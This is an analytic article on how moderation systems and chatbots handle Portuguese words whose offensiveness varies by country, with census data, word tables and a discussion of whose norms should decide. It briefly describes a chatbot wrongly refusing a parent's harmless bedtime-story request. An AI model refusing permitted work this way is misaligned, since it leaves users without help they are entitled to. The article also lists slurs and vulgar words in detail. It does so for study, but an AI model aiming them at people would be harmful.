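# Whose norms define offensiveness in Portuguese and other languages shared by several countries

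## Portuguese as one language with several national standards

Portuguese is the official language of Brazil, Portugal, Angola, Mozambique and several smaller countries, and its speakers do not always agree across countries on which words are insulting. In Portugal, *rapariga* is the ordinary word for a girl or young woman, as in *a rapariga chegou atrasada* ("the girl arrived late"). In Brazil, it can mean a prostitute. In the open dictionary Wiktionary, the entry *"moça" meaning in Portuguese* lists *rapariga* as a synonym for "girl, young lady" with the label "Portugal", and the entry *"prostituta" meaning in Portuguese* lists it as a synonym for "prostitute" with the label "Brazil". The second list labels *puta* vulgar and *pega* derogatory but has no such warning for *rapariga*, so a programmer who copied these labels into a filter would learn where the word is risky but not how rude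 it is.

Social media companies and chatbot developers have to decide how to handle *rapariga*, but their safety systems (any rule, classifier, reviewer or model training that determines what people may post or what a chatbot will say) usually treat Portuguese as a single language. A single rule that blocks the word removes the teacher's sentence, while one that allows it gives a Brazilian woman no protection from a stranger who calls her that. Context can resolve many cases, but whoever writes one rule for the rest has chosen one country's norms, perhaps without noticing.

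### Several centres of unequal weight

Linguists call a language pluricentric when it has several codified standard forms, usually belonging to different countries. A standard is codified when it has dictionaries, grammars and spelling rules that schools and newspapers treat as correct. English, Spanish and Arabic are pluricentric, while Japanese has only one formal standard. A national variety is the form of a language that people use in one country, whether or not anyone has codified it. Portuguese has two fully codified standards, the Brazilian and the European. Angolan and Mozambican Portuguese are recognisable national varieties, but neither has a body of dictionaries and grammars comparable to Brazil's or Portugal's.

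The centres of such a language seldom have equal influence. The Australian linguist Michael Clyne, who edited *Pluricentric Languages* (1992), distinguished dominant from non-dominant varieties. Population, wealth, political power, history and a publishing industry that exports dictionaries and textbooks all help to make a variety dominant. In Clyne's account, speakers of a dominant variety tend to take their own norms for the standard and to find other varieties quaint or faulty, when they know them at all. Educated people in the non-dominant countries often defer to the dominant country's norm, and when speakers of the two varieties talk, the non-dominant side usually adapts.

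Portuguese fits this scheme a little awkwardly because two countries are dominant in different ways. Brazil is dominant through its larger population and media industry, and Portugal through its older standard, which is also the formal model in Africa. Angola and Mozambique are non-dominant relative to both.

Clyne's point about knowledge matters more for moderation than the one about prestige. A company that hires its Portuguese-language staff from the dominant centre gets the people least likely to know how a word comes across in other Portuguese-speaking countries, or to suspect that they don't know.

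### How many people speak it, and as what

The table uses a recent census for each country. The figures for Brazil and Portugal count all residents, which approximates the number of Portuguese speakers because nearly everyone in both countries grows up with the language.

| Country | Census | People counted | Native speakers | Second-language speakers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brazil | 2022 | 203.1 million | nearly all | few |
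| Portugal | 2021 | 10.3 million | nearly all | few |
| Angola | 2024 | 36.6 million | about 16 million | perhaps 10 million (a projection) |
| Mozambique | 2017 | 22.2 million aged five and over | 3.7 million | 6.8 million |

General reference works give conflicting figures for Angola, including 12 million native speakers (48% of the population) and 26 million people (71%) who speak Portuguese at home. The national statistics institute, INE, has since published the final results of a newer census. *Resultados Definitivos do Recenseamento Geral da População e Habitação 2024* (2025) lists Portuguese as the mother tongue of 45.5% of the population. With 36.6 million residents, that is 16.7 million people, or 15.7 million if the language question covered only people aged two and over, as the questions on religion and ethnic group did. The older figure of 12 million is based on about the right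 percentage but an outdated population total.

The 71% comes from a different question, in the 2014 census, about which languages people usually spoke at home. In the 2014 data file, which INE's *Recenseamento Geral da População e Habitação* (2021) documents, each language is a separate yes-or-no item, so someone who spoke both Portuguese and Kimbundu at home could count for both. The 71% and 45.5% are therefore not comparable, and Portuguese did not collapse in the ten years between them. INE also reports for 2024 that most of the population usually speaks Portuguese at home.

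The figure of 26 million is odder, because it exceeds Angola's entire 2014 population of 25.8 million. It matches the 2014 percentage multiplied by the 2024 population, which is a reasonable projection but not a count. It would mean that roughly 10 million Angolans speak Portuguese at home but have another mother tongue. The figure leaves out anyone who speaks Portuguese only at work or school.

INE defines "mother tongue" loosely, as either the first language a child learns, generally one tied to the ethnic group the person identifies with, or the first language used for communication. A person's mother tongue can therefore differ from the language of their ethnic group. In INE's *Divulgação dos Resultados Definitivos do Censo 2024* (2025), a presentation of the same results, 27.0% of people identify as ethnically Kimbundu, while 10.8% have Kimbundu as their mother tongue. For the Ovimbundu,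 whose language is Umbundu, the shares are 29.1% and 17.1%. Much of the gap presumably consists of people whose mother tongue is Portuguese. The linguist Nádia José, in a 2025 overview of Angola's languages, attributes the spread of Portuguese to consistent state promotion, alongside policies that excluded and devalued the local languages.

Even by the lower estimate, Angola has about five million more native Portuguese speakers than Portugal has inhabitants. That alone makes it hard to defend treating Angolan usage as a minor variation on the European standard.

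In Mozambique, by contrast, most Portuguese speakers learned it as a second language. According to 2017 census figures reported in *A preparação didáctico-metodológica dos professores primários para o ensino do Português* (Pedro, 2021), about 10.5 million people (47.4%) speak Portuguese and 11.7 million do not. Only 16.6% have it as their mother tongue, and 16.8% speak it most often at home. The share of native speakers is 38.3% in urban areas, 5.1% in rural areas, and around 69% in the capital, Maputo. Pedro complains that first-year pupils in Maputo and in the rural district of Mecuburi get the same Portuguese textbook, though some already speak the language and others have barely heard it.

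The difference between native and second-language speakers matters for offence as well as for schooling. A person who learned Portuguese from a textbook may know what a word means without realising that it is offensive, or may associate it with a word from another language. So a panel of Maputo professionals who grew up speaking Portuguese could be a poor guide to how Mozambicans in general react to a word.

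### European on paper, local in the street

Angola and Mozambique both formally follow the European standard. Mozambique adopted it at independence in 1975, and schools, newspapers and legal documents there still follow it. Official and academic writing keeps spellings that Portugal has reformed. Angola's census report has *Director-Geral* and *excepto*, and Pedro's article has *didáctico*. Portugal now drops the silent *c* or *p* in these words.

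Everyday speech in Angola and Mozambique, by contrast, draws on the Bantu languages that most families speak or recently spoke. An Angolan may call a girl *garina*, where the Portuguese would use *rapariga* and Brazilians *garota*. A poor urban district is a *musseque* in Luanda, a *bairro de lata* in Lisbon and a *favela* in Rio. Mozambicans call a plot of farmland a *machamba*. They have also extended the meanings of ordinary Portuguese words, so *estrutura* ("structure") can mean the authorities and *situação* ("situation") can mean a war. A reviewer from Lisbon would easily read a sentence with those two words but could miss that it was about politics.

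Standards govern spelling and grammar, but they do not determine what insults people. Software makes this easy to forget, because many products offer only pt-BR for Brazil and pt-PT for Portugal, even though codes exist for Angola (pt-AO) and Mozambique (pt-MZ). A team that files Angola under pt-PT has good grounds for doing so on spelling, but it is guessing that the same things insult people in both countries.

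Brazilian Portuguese is widely heard in other Portuguese-speaking countries. Portuguese television began showing Brazilian soap operas in 1977 with *Gabriela*, and Luanda's largest open-air market was named after another, *Roque Santeiro*. YouTube and music have since brought Brazilian speech to younger audiences. Much less media reaches Brazil from the other countries, and many Brazilians find European pronunciation hard to follow. So plenty of people in Portugal probably know that *rapariga* is rude in Brazil, while a Brazilian may never have come across its harmless sense. Someone in Porto who has watched Brazilian television for decades may still call the neighbour's daughter a *rapariga*, even if they know the word is rude in Brazil, and would be puzzled if a platform closed their account for it.

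### Vulgar, insulting, hateful or merely political

"Offensive" covers several kinds of language that call for different rules. A taboo word is vulgar or improper to say, whether or not it insults anyone. *Que merda de trânsito* ("what shitty traffic") contains a taboo word but insults nobody, and a service for adults might well allow it.

A slur, such as the Brazilian word *viado* for gay men, insults people for belonging to a group, which may be defined by race, nationality or sexual orientation. *Viado* is also a reclaimed slur, because some gay Brazilians use it affectionately among themselves. A filter that matches only the word will block these uses too, even though they come from the people it was meant to protect.

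Hate speech attacks people because of a protected characteristic, and it can do so without offensive words. *Os ciganos são todos ladrões* ("Roma are all thieves") uses only everyday vocabulary, so a word filter will let it through, even though it does more harm than swearing about traffic.

Some phrases carry a political position without being vulgar or attacking anyone. *Guerra do Ultramar*, "the Overseas War", is an older Portuguese name for the wars of 1961 to 1974 in Angola, Mozambique and Guinea-Bissau. Many Portuguese veterans use it as a plain name, and the monument to the dead in Lisbon honours the *combatentes do Ultramar*. To an Angolan who calls the same war the struggle for national liberation, the phrase can imply that Angola was an overseas part of Portugal. It would be absurd to delete the phrase, but a chatbot that used it as the neutral term when answering an Angolan pupil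 would be taking a side.

*Rapariga* shows why these categories should be kept separate. In Brazil, it is a sexual insult when aimed at a woman. A company might treat it as sex-based hate speech or as ordinary harassment, depending on its rules. In Portugal, it belongs in none of these categories. Two moderators could therefore agree on what the word means in each country and still disagree about whether to delete a post.

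### What the parts of a safety system decide

A moderation classifier is a program that scores how likely a text is to break a given rule, typically on a scale from 0 to 1. It gets its standards from examples that people, called annotators, have labeled as offensive or not. The company sets a threshold, say 0.8, and removes texts that score above it or passes them to a person. Lowering the threshold leads to more wrongful removals of harmless texts but less missed abuse, where a text that breaks the rule stays up.

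Modern classifiers use the whole sentence, so even one trained on Brazilian examples may well accept *a rapariga chegou atrasada* ("the girl arrived late"). Short posts such as *olha aquela rapariga* ("look at that girl") are harder, because the same words are idle chatter in Porto and possibly an insult in Recife. A classifier whose only input is the text must give both posts the same score, so no threshold can separate them.

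A human reviewer deciding whether a post breaks a written policy can often see the surrounding conversation, the account and the picture, and these frequently show which country the post comes from. But reviewers also judge words by how offensive they sound to them, so two conscientious reviewers, one from São Paulo and one from Lisbon, can apply the same sentence of policy to the same post and reach opposite decisions.

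A chatbot requires more decisions because it writes text as well as judging it. Its developers decide, mostly through training, how it interprets a user's words, whether it answers, and which words it uses. Suppose a parent in Coimbra asks for a bedtime story about *uma rapariga de oito anos*, an eight-year-old girl. A chatbot with Brazilian norms could read this as a request to sexualise a child and refuse. One with Portuguese norms would write the story, but might then offend a user in Recife by using the same word for their daughter.

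## Listing the words that offend in one country and not in another

A developer who wants a chatbot to write the story in Coimbra without insulting the family in Recife needs a list of words like *rapariga*. Marking each word as offensive or inoffensive in each country doesn't give enough information, because what a word means, how harsh it is and who may say it can all vary between countries. A fix for one of these differences often fails for another.

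### Five kinds of difference

Some words have different meanings in Brazil and Portugal. In *Tabus linguísticos nas capitais do Brasil*, Benke (2012) recorded the Brazilian sense of *rapariga*, "prostitute", in 13 of 25 state capitals. A less well-known example is *cabra* ("goat"), which Silva-Nasser (2023) used as an emotionally neutral word in a study of swearwords in Rio de Janeiro, *Uma análise psico e sociolinguística das propriedades dimensionais das palavras tabu*. In Portugal, it is also an insult to women. In *O calão no Português Europeu*, Gonçalves (2016) cites a newspaper report about a member of Madeira's regional parliament who called another member *cabra*.

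Candidates in Portuguese include *puto* (a kid in Portugal, a coarse word for "furious" in Brazil), *bicha* (traditionally a queue in Portugal, a slur for gay men in Brazil) and *paneleiro* (a slur for gay men in Portugal that a Brazilian might take for "pan-maker"). In Spanish, the verb *coger* means "to take" in Spain but is a vulgar word for having sex in Argentina and Mexico. A system has to work out from the sentence or the country which meaning the writer intended. A rudeness score halfway between the harmless meaning and the offensive one would be wrong in both countries.

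Other words keep the same meaning across borders but are more offensive in some countries than in others. The most important pair is *preto* and *negro*, which can both refer to a Black person. In Brazil, the census offers *preta* as a colour category and Black activists speak of the *movimento negro*, so neither word is simply an insult there. Yet *Uma investigação semântica sobre injúrias e ofensas derivadas de nomes de animais* (Silva, 2024) lists *preta* and *negro* as pejorative terms based on race. The list gives no contexts that would show when either word is hostile. People often describe *preto* as the harsher word in Portugal, but this would need to be checked with Black Portuguese speakers. Angolans and Mozambicans may judge both words differently, since most people in their countries are Black.

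Knowing the country is therefore not enough to tell whether *preto* or *negro* is offensive. Banning either word would remove ordinary discussion of race, including posts by Black users. Moderators need examples of hostile and neutral uses from each country, and chatbot developers need to know which word the people being described prefer.

Names for foreigners and migrants make up a third group. Kasama (2015), in *Etnofaulismos e os dicionários monolíngues brasileiros*, found 87 derogatory references to foreigners in four Brazilian dictionaries. Regional names can also be slurs within a country, and Silva gives the example of *paraíba*, which some people in Brazil's Southeast use for anyone from the Northeast. Silva compares it with *canalha* ("scoundrel"), which expresses an opinion only of the person being insulted. Calling João a *paraíba* also identifies him as a Northeasterner, so the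 contempt extends to everyone from the region. Paraíba is also the name of a state, so a filter that blocked the word would remove ordinary text about the state, such as weather reports.

Nicknames like *brazuca* for Brazilians, and *portuga* or *tuga* for the Portuguese, can be friendly or hostile, depending heavily on who says them about whom. The best judges of whether a nickname is insulting are the people called by it, in the place where they hear it. In Lisbon, the best judges of *brazuca* are Brazilian immigrants, who may disagree with both Portuguese reviewers and Brazilians in São Paulo.

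A group may also reclaim a slur in only one country. Silva correctly classes *bicha* and *sapatão* (a word for a lesbian) as slurs, but a moderator who relies on that label will make a mistake when a Brazilian lesbian calls herself *sapatão*. Moderators have removed posts containing *sapatão* or the Argentine *puto*. Many Colombians use *marica*, a slur for gay men, as a casual form of address between friends. The list needs a separate field for which groups use a word for themselves, and where. The severity score for *sapatão* should stay the same, because the word is just as hostile when a stranger shouts it.

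Finally, vulgar words that target no group can differ in strength from one country to another. *Bunda* is an everyday Brazilian word for the buttocks. Correia, Bandeira and Freitas (2020), in *Tabus linguísticos de decoro no guineense*, asked 50 students from Guinea-Bissau at a Brazilian university what they called this part of the body in Guinean Creole, a separate language with a largely Portuguese vocabulary. Forty preferred *rabada*, six preferred *bunda*, three used both and one said *kadera*. One student grew up believing *bunda* was a swearword and became comfortable using it only after moving to Brazil. Another used it with friends but switched to *rabada* with older people.

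*Bunda* can also mean "vagina" in the creole, so the difference may be in meaning as well as strength. An adjustable setting is probably still enough. A children's app could avoid the word with users from Guinea-Bissau, and nobody would need to delete it as abuse.

### Fifteen words in four countries

The table gives the sense and force of each word, with the source for each cell. A cell is marked "unknown" if it has no supporting dictionary entry or study, but the word may still be common in that country, and it may still offend.

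| Word | Brazil | Portugal | Angola | Mozambique |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *rapariga* | prostitute; pejorative, mostly Northeastern (Benke) | girl; neutral (dictionaries in Benke) | unknown | unknown |
| *menina* | girl; neutral (an informant in Benke) | can mean prostitute; derogatory (*"prostituta" meaning in Portuguese*) | unknown | unknown |
| *cabra* | goat; neutral (Silva-Nasser) | insult to a woman (Gonçalves) | unknown | unknown |
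| *corno* | man whose wife is unfaithful; the commonest term (Benke) | plural *cornos*, "head"; coarse (Gonçalves) | unknown | unknown |
| *bicha* | gay man; slur (Silva) | unknown | unknown | unknown |
| *sapatão* | lesbian; slur (Silva) | unknown | unknown | unknown |
| *paneleiro* | unknown | insult to a man (Gonçalves) | unknown | unknown |
| *preta*, *negro* | Black person; can be pejorative (Silva) | unknown | unknown | unknown |
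| *paraíba* | Northeasterner; slur in the Southeast (Silva) | unknown | unknown | unknown |
| *quenga* | prostitute; vulgar (dictionaries in Benke) | unknown | prostitute; vulgar (*"prostituta" meaning in Portuguese*) | unknown |
| *bunda* | buttocks; everyday (Correia and colleagues) | unknown | unknown | unknown |
| *puta* | prostitute; pejorative (Benke); also an intensifier (Silva-Nasser) | vulgar; newspapers mask it (Gonçalves) | unknown | unknown |
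| *merda* | "shit"; taboo but very common (Silva-Nasser) | vulgar; some newspapers mask it (Gonçalves) | unknown | unknown |
| *porra* | taboo, but a filler word in Rio (Silva-Nasser) | swearword, stronger than *fogo* ("fire", a mild oath) (Gonçalves) | unknown | unknown |

Of the 28 cells for Angola and Mozambique, 27 are unknown. The one filled cell does not support filling the rest from the column for Portugal, even though both countries follow the European standard in writing. The Wiktionary entry *"prostituta" meaning in Portuguese* labels *quenga* as vulgar in Angola and Brazil and does not mention Portugal. This is weak evidence for grouping Angola with Brazil, because it is a single label in a dictionary that volunteers edit.

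Copying a list from Brazil would be no safer. By the usual account, Brazilians got *bunda* from Angola's Kimbundu, but a moderator can't tell from that history how rude the word is in Luanda today.

The table lists the offensiveness of *bicha* in Portugal as unknown, even though Brazilians often hear that the word means a queue there. That may be true for a sixty-year-old in Lisbon but out of date for a twenty-year-old who grew up with Brazilian videos. A safety system has to deal with both people, so anecdotes from tourists aren't enough to classify the word.

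### Differences inside Brazil

Even the Brazil column, which has many entries, leaves out large regional differences. Benke used interviews from the Brazilian linguistic atlas project with 200 people in 25 state capitals, eight per city. The interviewers chose people who had grown up locally, including younger and older adults, men and women, and people with a basic or a university education. When asked for names for "a woman who sells herself to any man", they gave 66 different terms.

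*Rapariga* made up 14.85% of the answers in the Northeast, 6.35% in the Centre-West, and less than 2% in the North and Southeast. Nobody in the three southern capitals gave it. People could give several answers, so these percentages understate the share of people who gave the word. The Northeastern figure fits 34 mentions among 229 answers. The region's nine capitals had 72 informants, so nearly half of them gave the word if each mention came from a different person.

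One interviewee, an older woman in Recife with a university degree, said that people there used *rapariga* but that she didn't know about other places. Her uncertainty was reasonable, since the interviewers didn't record the word at all in São Paulo or Porto Alegre. A company that recruited all its Brazilian reviewers in those cities could miss an insult familiar in Recife.

Older informants also supplied 68% of the mentions of *rapariga*, so a panel of young reviewers might underestimate how offensive it is, even in the right region. Women supplied 59% of the mentions of *rapariga*, whereas men supplied 64% of the mentions of *puta*. Benke suggests that women tend to choose milder terms and that *rapariga* may be one of them, although the same study classes it as pejorative. This comes closest to showing how rude the word is in Brazil, but it is an inference from who says the word, and nobody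 asked the women whether they would mind being called a *rapariga*.

A single state can have a large vocabulary of its own. Pereira and Silveira (2024), in *Léxico e imaginário social*, found 26 words for a prostitute in 126 answers from Maranhão, in the Northeast. In the atlas data, *prostituta* turned up in every capital and *puta* in every one except Belém. The Northeast and the South share these core terms and differ in the rest, roughly as Brazil and Portugal do. The contrast is less neat than the one drawn by the lexicographer Mário Souto Maior, quoted by Silva-Nasser, who wrote that a swearword in the Northeast is a polite word in the South, and vice versa.

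### How much a word offends, and whom

The atlas interviews show which words people produce. To find out how the words affect people, Silva-Nasser analysed ratings by 152 university students from greater Rio, aged 18 to 35. The students rated 200 words, 50 of them taboo and the rest positive, negative or neutral, on scales from 1 to 9. Two of the scales measured how offensive the student personally found a word and how offensive they thought it was to other people.

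Students thought taboo words offended others more than themselves. Religious and non-religious students gave similar answers about other people but different ones about themselves. Students with no religion gave the top score for personal offence in about 12% of their ratings of taboo words, compared with 16% for religious students and 19% for those who had a religion but didn't practise it. Men and women didn't differ significantly on either question, although women said they used the words less.

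Anyone comparing countries has to distinguish between whether a word offends the respondents themselves and whether they think it offends people in general. If a survey in Lisbon asked "does this offend you?" and one in Rio asked "does this offend people?", Rio's residents would probably seem more easily offended even if residents of both cities felt the same.

The ratings also show that "taboo" is a poor substitute for "offensive". The students found *retardado* ("retarded") the most offensive of the taboo words. *Piranha* and *vadia*, two insults for a woman with many sexual partners, scored 8 or 9 for offensiveness in 71% of ratings. *Porra*, literally a vulgar word for semen, was the most familiar taboo word, and Silva-Nasser notes that people in Rio use it as a conversational filler. Several sexual terms on the taboo list, such as *orgasmo*, had positive associations for many students.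 A company that built a list of abuse from swearwords alone would catch a lot of harmless talk and could miss *retardado*, because doctors might once have used that word in their reports.

Gonçalves looked at how people in Portugal write slang in online comments, blogs, novels and the press. Newspapers often mask a word by printing only its first letter, which gives some idea of what editors consider unprintable. Editors within Portugal disagreed about *merda*, which the daily *Público* printed in full and *Diário de Notícias* reduced to its first letter.

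Newspapers' masking of words is a poor guide to the harm those words do. In its report on the Madeiran politician, *Público* masked *puta* and the word for "cock" but printed *paneleiros* and *cabra* in full. Gonçalves reasonably considers the words printed in full less obscene, but *paneleiros* is the one that attacks a group. A developer who rated severity by what these newspapers mask would rank this homophobic slur below an ordinary swearword.

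Student ratings from Rio and editors' habits in Lisbon can't be placed on one scale, so they don't show whether *merda* is more offensive in one city than the other, even though the table has entries for both countries. To find out, someone would have to ask matched groups in the two cities the same question about the same sentence.

### Putting the list together

A sensible order is to find candidates in dictionaries, check them in text from each country, and then take them to native speakers. Dictionaries come first because they are quick to search. A compiler can search each country's national and slang dictionaries for words that have a pejorative label, or an extra meaning, in only one country.

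Regional labels in dictionaries are unreliable. Two major Brazilian dictionaries assign *biscate*, another word for a prostitute, to São Paulo, but Benke found it in Campo Grande, Cuiabá and Curitiba instead. The dictionaries assign *rampeira* to the South, but it turned up in Cuiabá and in Macapá, near the mouth of the Amazon. They also list *rapariga* for the state of Goiás, but none of the eight people asked in the capital mentioned it. This is weaker evidence against the labels than finding a word in an unexpected place, because a word's absence among eight people proves little about a whole state.

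The pejorative labels are also inconsistent. Kasama found 19 usage labels on the 87 references to foreigners, so a difference between two entries may come from the editors rather than from speakers. Some words may be missing. Auatt, Reis Júnior and Martins suggest that ideology and personal belief may influence whether swearwords get into dictionaries and grammars. Including vulgar words can also draw complaints. Gonçalves recounts that parents in Portugal objected in 2010 to a school dictionary because it included vulgar words for sex and the genitals.

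Dictionaries are least reliable about usage in other countries. One of the Brazilian dictionaries that Benke consulted defines Portuguese *rapariga* as a country girl, although in Portugal the word also applies to girls in cities. Older comparisons are also dated. Rodrigues (1981), in *Português do Brasil e português de Portugal*, drew differences in vocabulary from a Collins pocket dictionary. Such a list can suggest words to check, but it can't establish what offends people now.

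The second step is to look for each candidate in recent text from each country, such as comments, forums and local news, to see who uses the word, about whom and in what tone. For Angola and Mozambique, this means text by people in Luanda or Maputo, since text from a Lisbon website is no substitute. A site's address is only a clue to where a writer comes from, because a Mozambican, or a Brazilian living in Porto, can comment on a Portuguese newspaper.

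A plain word search will miss many examples because people disguise what they write. Among comments on music videos, mostly by Portuguese artists, Gonçalves found *caralho* ("cock") shortened to *crl* and *crlh*, *merda* to *mrd*, and *filho da puta* ("son of a whore") to *fdp*. Existing collections of text can also make taboo words look rare. In the one that Silva-Nasser consulted, they were roughly a tenth as frequent as the other words in her experiment. She attributes this partly to the collection underrepresenting taboo words. A low count is therefore a bad reason to drop a word from the list.

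Native speakers come last, and their two tasks need different numbers of people. A small group can suggest many words. In *Estudo sociolinguístico do conhecimento de itens lexicais tabus referentes ao ato sexual*, Carvalho (2025) questioned 24 people in greater Belo Horizonte about 16 sexual concepts and collected 531 variants. Carvalho detected no difference by sex, age or sexual orientation in who knew the variants, but a modest difference could easily go unnoticed in so small a sample.

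A broader group should grade the words, because people who know the same word may not find it equally offensive. The compiler should recruit people of different ages, regions, levels of education and religious backgrounds in each country, along with members of any group that the word names. Education is easy to overlook when recruiting through universities. In the atlas interviews, people with only a basic education supplied 70% of the mentions of *mulher vagabunda*, roughly "slut". Graduates could recognise the phrase but would be less likely to know how people use it.

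Where informants live matters as much as where they were born. The Guinean students Correia and colleagues studied were living in Brazil, and at least one had grown used to *bunda* there. The study is useful because that student could describe the change. A compiler who asked only for a current rating would have recorded Brazilian influence as Guinean usage.

People can also know that a word is rude without reacting to it as strongly as those who grew up with it. Silva-Nasser describes a 2021 experiment by Sendek and colleagues, who recorded the brain activity of American readers as they saw American and British taboo words. The readers recognised the British words as taboo, but only the American words, which they had met in their own lives, produced a stronger response 0.5 to 0.8 seconds after the word appeared. By the same logic, a Portuguese informant who has learned from soap operas that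 *rapariga* is rude in Brazil can put it on the list, but a Brazilian from the Northeast should decide how severe it is.

Self-reports need checking too. Some of the Rio students reported always using certain taboo words, including *puta* and *retardado*, then said in a questionnaire afterwards that they never swore. Silva-Nasser thinks they may have had different uses of *puta* in mind. *Um puta apartamento* is "a hell of an apartment", while *ela é uma puta* ("she's a whore") is an attack. Ratings of isolated words can't separate these uses, so informants should see each word in a few short sentences, including a friendly use and a hostile one, and say who they imagine is speaking.

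When informants disagree, the list should record their differing answers instead of an average, along with the date and the number of informants. An entry for *rapariga* might read: Portugal, girl, neutral; Brazil, prostitute, pejorative, recorded in all nine Northeastern capitals and four others, more often from older people, severity not measured; Angola and Mozambique, unknown. With this entry, a moderation team could allow the word in Porto, check the context in Recife, and ask someone in Luanda before writing a rule for Angola.

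## Choosing whose norms decide

A word list can record *rapariga* as neutral in Portugal and pejorative in Brazil, but a company still needs a rule about whose norms count when someone in Porto writes a comment that someone in Recife reads. Two invented posts show how the choice of rule can change a moderator's decision.

In the first example, a woman in Porto writes *que rapariga linda!* ("what a lovely girl!") under a photograph of her cousin's teenage daughter, who lives in Recife. The girl's school friends see the comment and don't know that the writer is Portuguese. In the second example, a Brazilian student in Lisbon writes *aquele preto é o melhor professor da faculdade* ("that Black man is the best teacher in the faculty") about a Portuguese lecturer.

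*Rapariga* has two separate meanings. People agree on whom *preto* describes but disagree on how offensive it is. The second test assumes that *preto* is an ordinary description where the student grew up and an insult to many people in Lisbon. This assumption has not yet been confirmed.

| Whose norms decide | *Que rapariga linda!* | *Aquele preto é o melhor professor* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The speaker's community | stays | stays |
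| The target's community | goes | goes |
| The audience | stays for readers in Porto, goes for readers in Recife | goes for readers in Lisbon, stays for readers in the student's home town |
| The majority of all speakers | goes if Brazil votes as a bloc, otherwise unclear | stays |
| Removal if any country objects | goes | goes |
| Removal only if all countries object | stays | stays |
| One global standard | depends on who writes it | depends on who writes it |

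### What each rule gets wrong

Judging people by their own community's norms is appealing because those are the norms they know, but "community" has to mean speakers of the same national variety. The linguist Nunberg (2016), in *The Social Life of Slurs*, points out that people mostly use slurs among themselves, out of earshot of the people they are talking about. Slurs are unremarkable within such a group, so a rule based on the group's own norms would excuse racists whose friends are also racist.

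A speaker's membership in the insulted group doesn't settle whether a word is offensive either. In *South Africa slurs*, the Oversight Board, which hears users' appeals against Meta's moderation, upheld the removal of a post about race and poverty because it contained a slur that was degrading in the South African context. According to the Board's summary, the user's profile picture and banner each showed a Black person.

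The target's rule rests on a doctrine that, according to Nunberg, entered American public life in the 1950s and 1960s. Under it, every group may decide what others should call it and, more importantly, what they should not. The doctrine can't apply to every group. French speakers call fascists *fachos*, for example, and few people think fascists should be able to forbid the word. A company therefore has to decide which groups deserve protection before it asks any of them about a word, and it usually does so centrally.

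A rule based on the audience's norms suits a platform that can hide a post in one country and show it in another. But writers can't predict who will read them, and a comment that was harmless when posted could later break the rule because a Brazilian account shared it. Complaints are also a poor measure of offence, because some readers complain out of hostility. In the case behind the Oversight Board's *Reclaiming Arabic words* (2022), the owner of an Instagram account about queer Arab culture said that homophobic trolls reported its posts in large numbers.

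Removing every word that any one country finds offensive also removes many words that are harmless elsewhere. Suppose each of four countries has 50 words that only its own people find offensive. This rule would remove all 200 words everywhere, so each country would lose 150 that nobody there minds. Requiring all four countries to object would remove none of the 200, including those that are vicious insults in one country.

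### Counting votes

The majority rule sounds the most democratic. Portuguese has about 203 million native speakers in Brazil, 16 million in Angola, 10 million in Portugal and 4 million in Mozambique, based on the census figures given earlier. A panel of 100 people in proportion to these 233 million speakers would have 87 Brazilians, seven Angolans, four Portuguese and two Mozambicans.

A side needs just under 117 million votes to win. If 58% of Brazilians agree about a word, they win even if every native speaker in the other three countries disagrees. Counting second-language speakers adds about 17 million people in Angola and Mozambique. This lowers Brazil's share to 81% and raises the agreement Brazilians need to 62%. Either way, the other countries can affect the result only when Brazilians are fairly evenly split.

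Under the assumption about *preto*, the student's post would stay up no matter how strongly people in Lisbon objected. The result for *rapariga* is harder to predict. If Brazil voted as a bloc, the word would be classed as offensive everywhere, including Porto. But interviewers for the linguistic atlas recorded the insulting sense mainly in the Northeast, which has just over a quarter of Brazil's population. If everyone there objected and no other Brazilian did, they would be outvoted, with about 55 million people out of 233 million, and the word would be classed as inoffensive even in Recife.

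Giving each country one vote would stop Brazil from deciding alone, but it would give a native speaker in Mozambique about 55 times the weight of one in Brazil, or 19 times if second-language speakers count. The result would also depend on which countries vote. The Community of Portuguese Language Countries has nine members, including Equatorial Guinea, where Portuguese is an official language but few people speak it. Equatorial Guinea, Cape Verde, Guinea-Bissau, São Tomé and Príncipe, and East Timor together have fewer inhabitants than Portugal, but they could outvote the other four. The majority in each country would still decide its vote, so Black people in Portugal would have little say over *preto*.

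Another option is to let only the people a word targets vote on it. For *preto*, the result largely depends on how that group is defined. In Brazil's 2022 census, about 21 million people described their colour as *preta* and 92 million as *parda*, meaning brown or mixed. Angola and Mozambique have roughly 36 million Portuguese speakers, nearly all of them Black, so they would outnumber the Brazilians if only those who chose *preta* could vote. But Brazilian law counts *pardos* as part of the Black population, and if they voted too, Brazilians would outnumber the Africans by about three to one. In either case, Black people in Lisbon would be too few to change the result, even though they would have to live with it.

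Letting the people a word insults vote on whether it is offensive is unfair in a different way for *rapariga*. The word is an ordinary term for a girl in Portugal and insults nobody there, so women in Brazil would decide whether people in Porto could keep using it.

A vote could also require less than a majority. In the dispute over the name of the Washington Redskins, an American football team, polls suggested that most Americans found the name respectful. But Nunberg, an expert witness for the Native Americans challenging it, reports that the trademark authorities cancelled its registration in 2014, noting that the word was offensive to a "substantial composite" of American Indians. In 2017 the Supreme Court struck down the ban on disparaging trademarks as a violation of free speech. A company could still use the same threshold by counting only the group that the word names, in the place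 where people use it, and acting if a substantial share objects.

### Where the offence lies

Whose norms should count depends partly on what makes a word offensive, and philosophers disagree about that. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pejorative Language* distinguishes theories that attribute the offence to a word's content from deflationism, which denies that pejoratives have any specifically derogatory content.

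A group of linguists defended the first view in *Response to Pullum on slurs*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log. They wrote that an expression of racial hatred is literally part of the meaning of the best-known English slur for Black people. In *A Defense of Lexical Accounts of Slurs*, the philosopher Antony (2025) also locates the offence in the word, arguing that hearers take offence because they recognise it.

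If a word's offensiveness is part of its meaning, the woman in Porto has a complete defence. She used the Portuguese word for a girl, and the schoolfriends in Recife mistook it for a different word, as a Mexican might when a Spaniard talks about *coger* a taxi. The student's defence is weaker because *preto* refers to the same people in both countries. Defenders of this theory would have to say that contempt is part of the word's meaning in Lisbon but not in the student's home town, and then decide which of the two words a Brazilian in Lisbon has used.

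In 2013 the philosophers Luvell Anderson and Ernie Lepore proposed that a slur differs from a neutral word for the same group only because it is prohibited. Once the relevant authorities declare a word a slur, anyone who utters it breaks the ban. Bolinger explains in *The Pragmatics of Slurs* that, on this account, people take offence because the speaker flagrantly disregards the targeted community's wishes.

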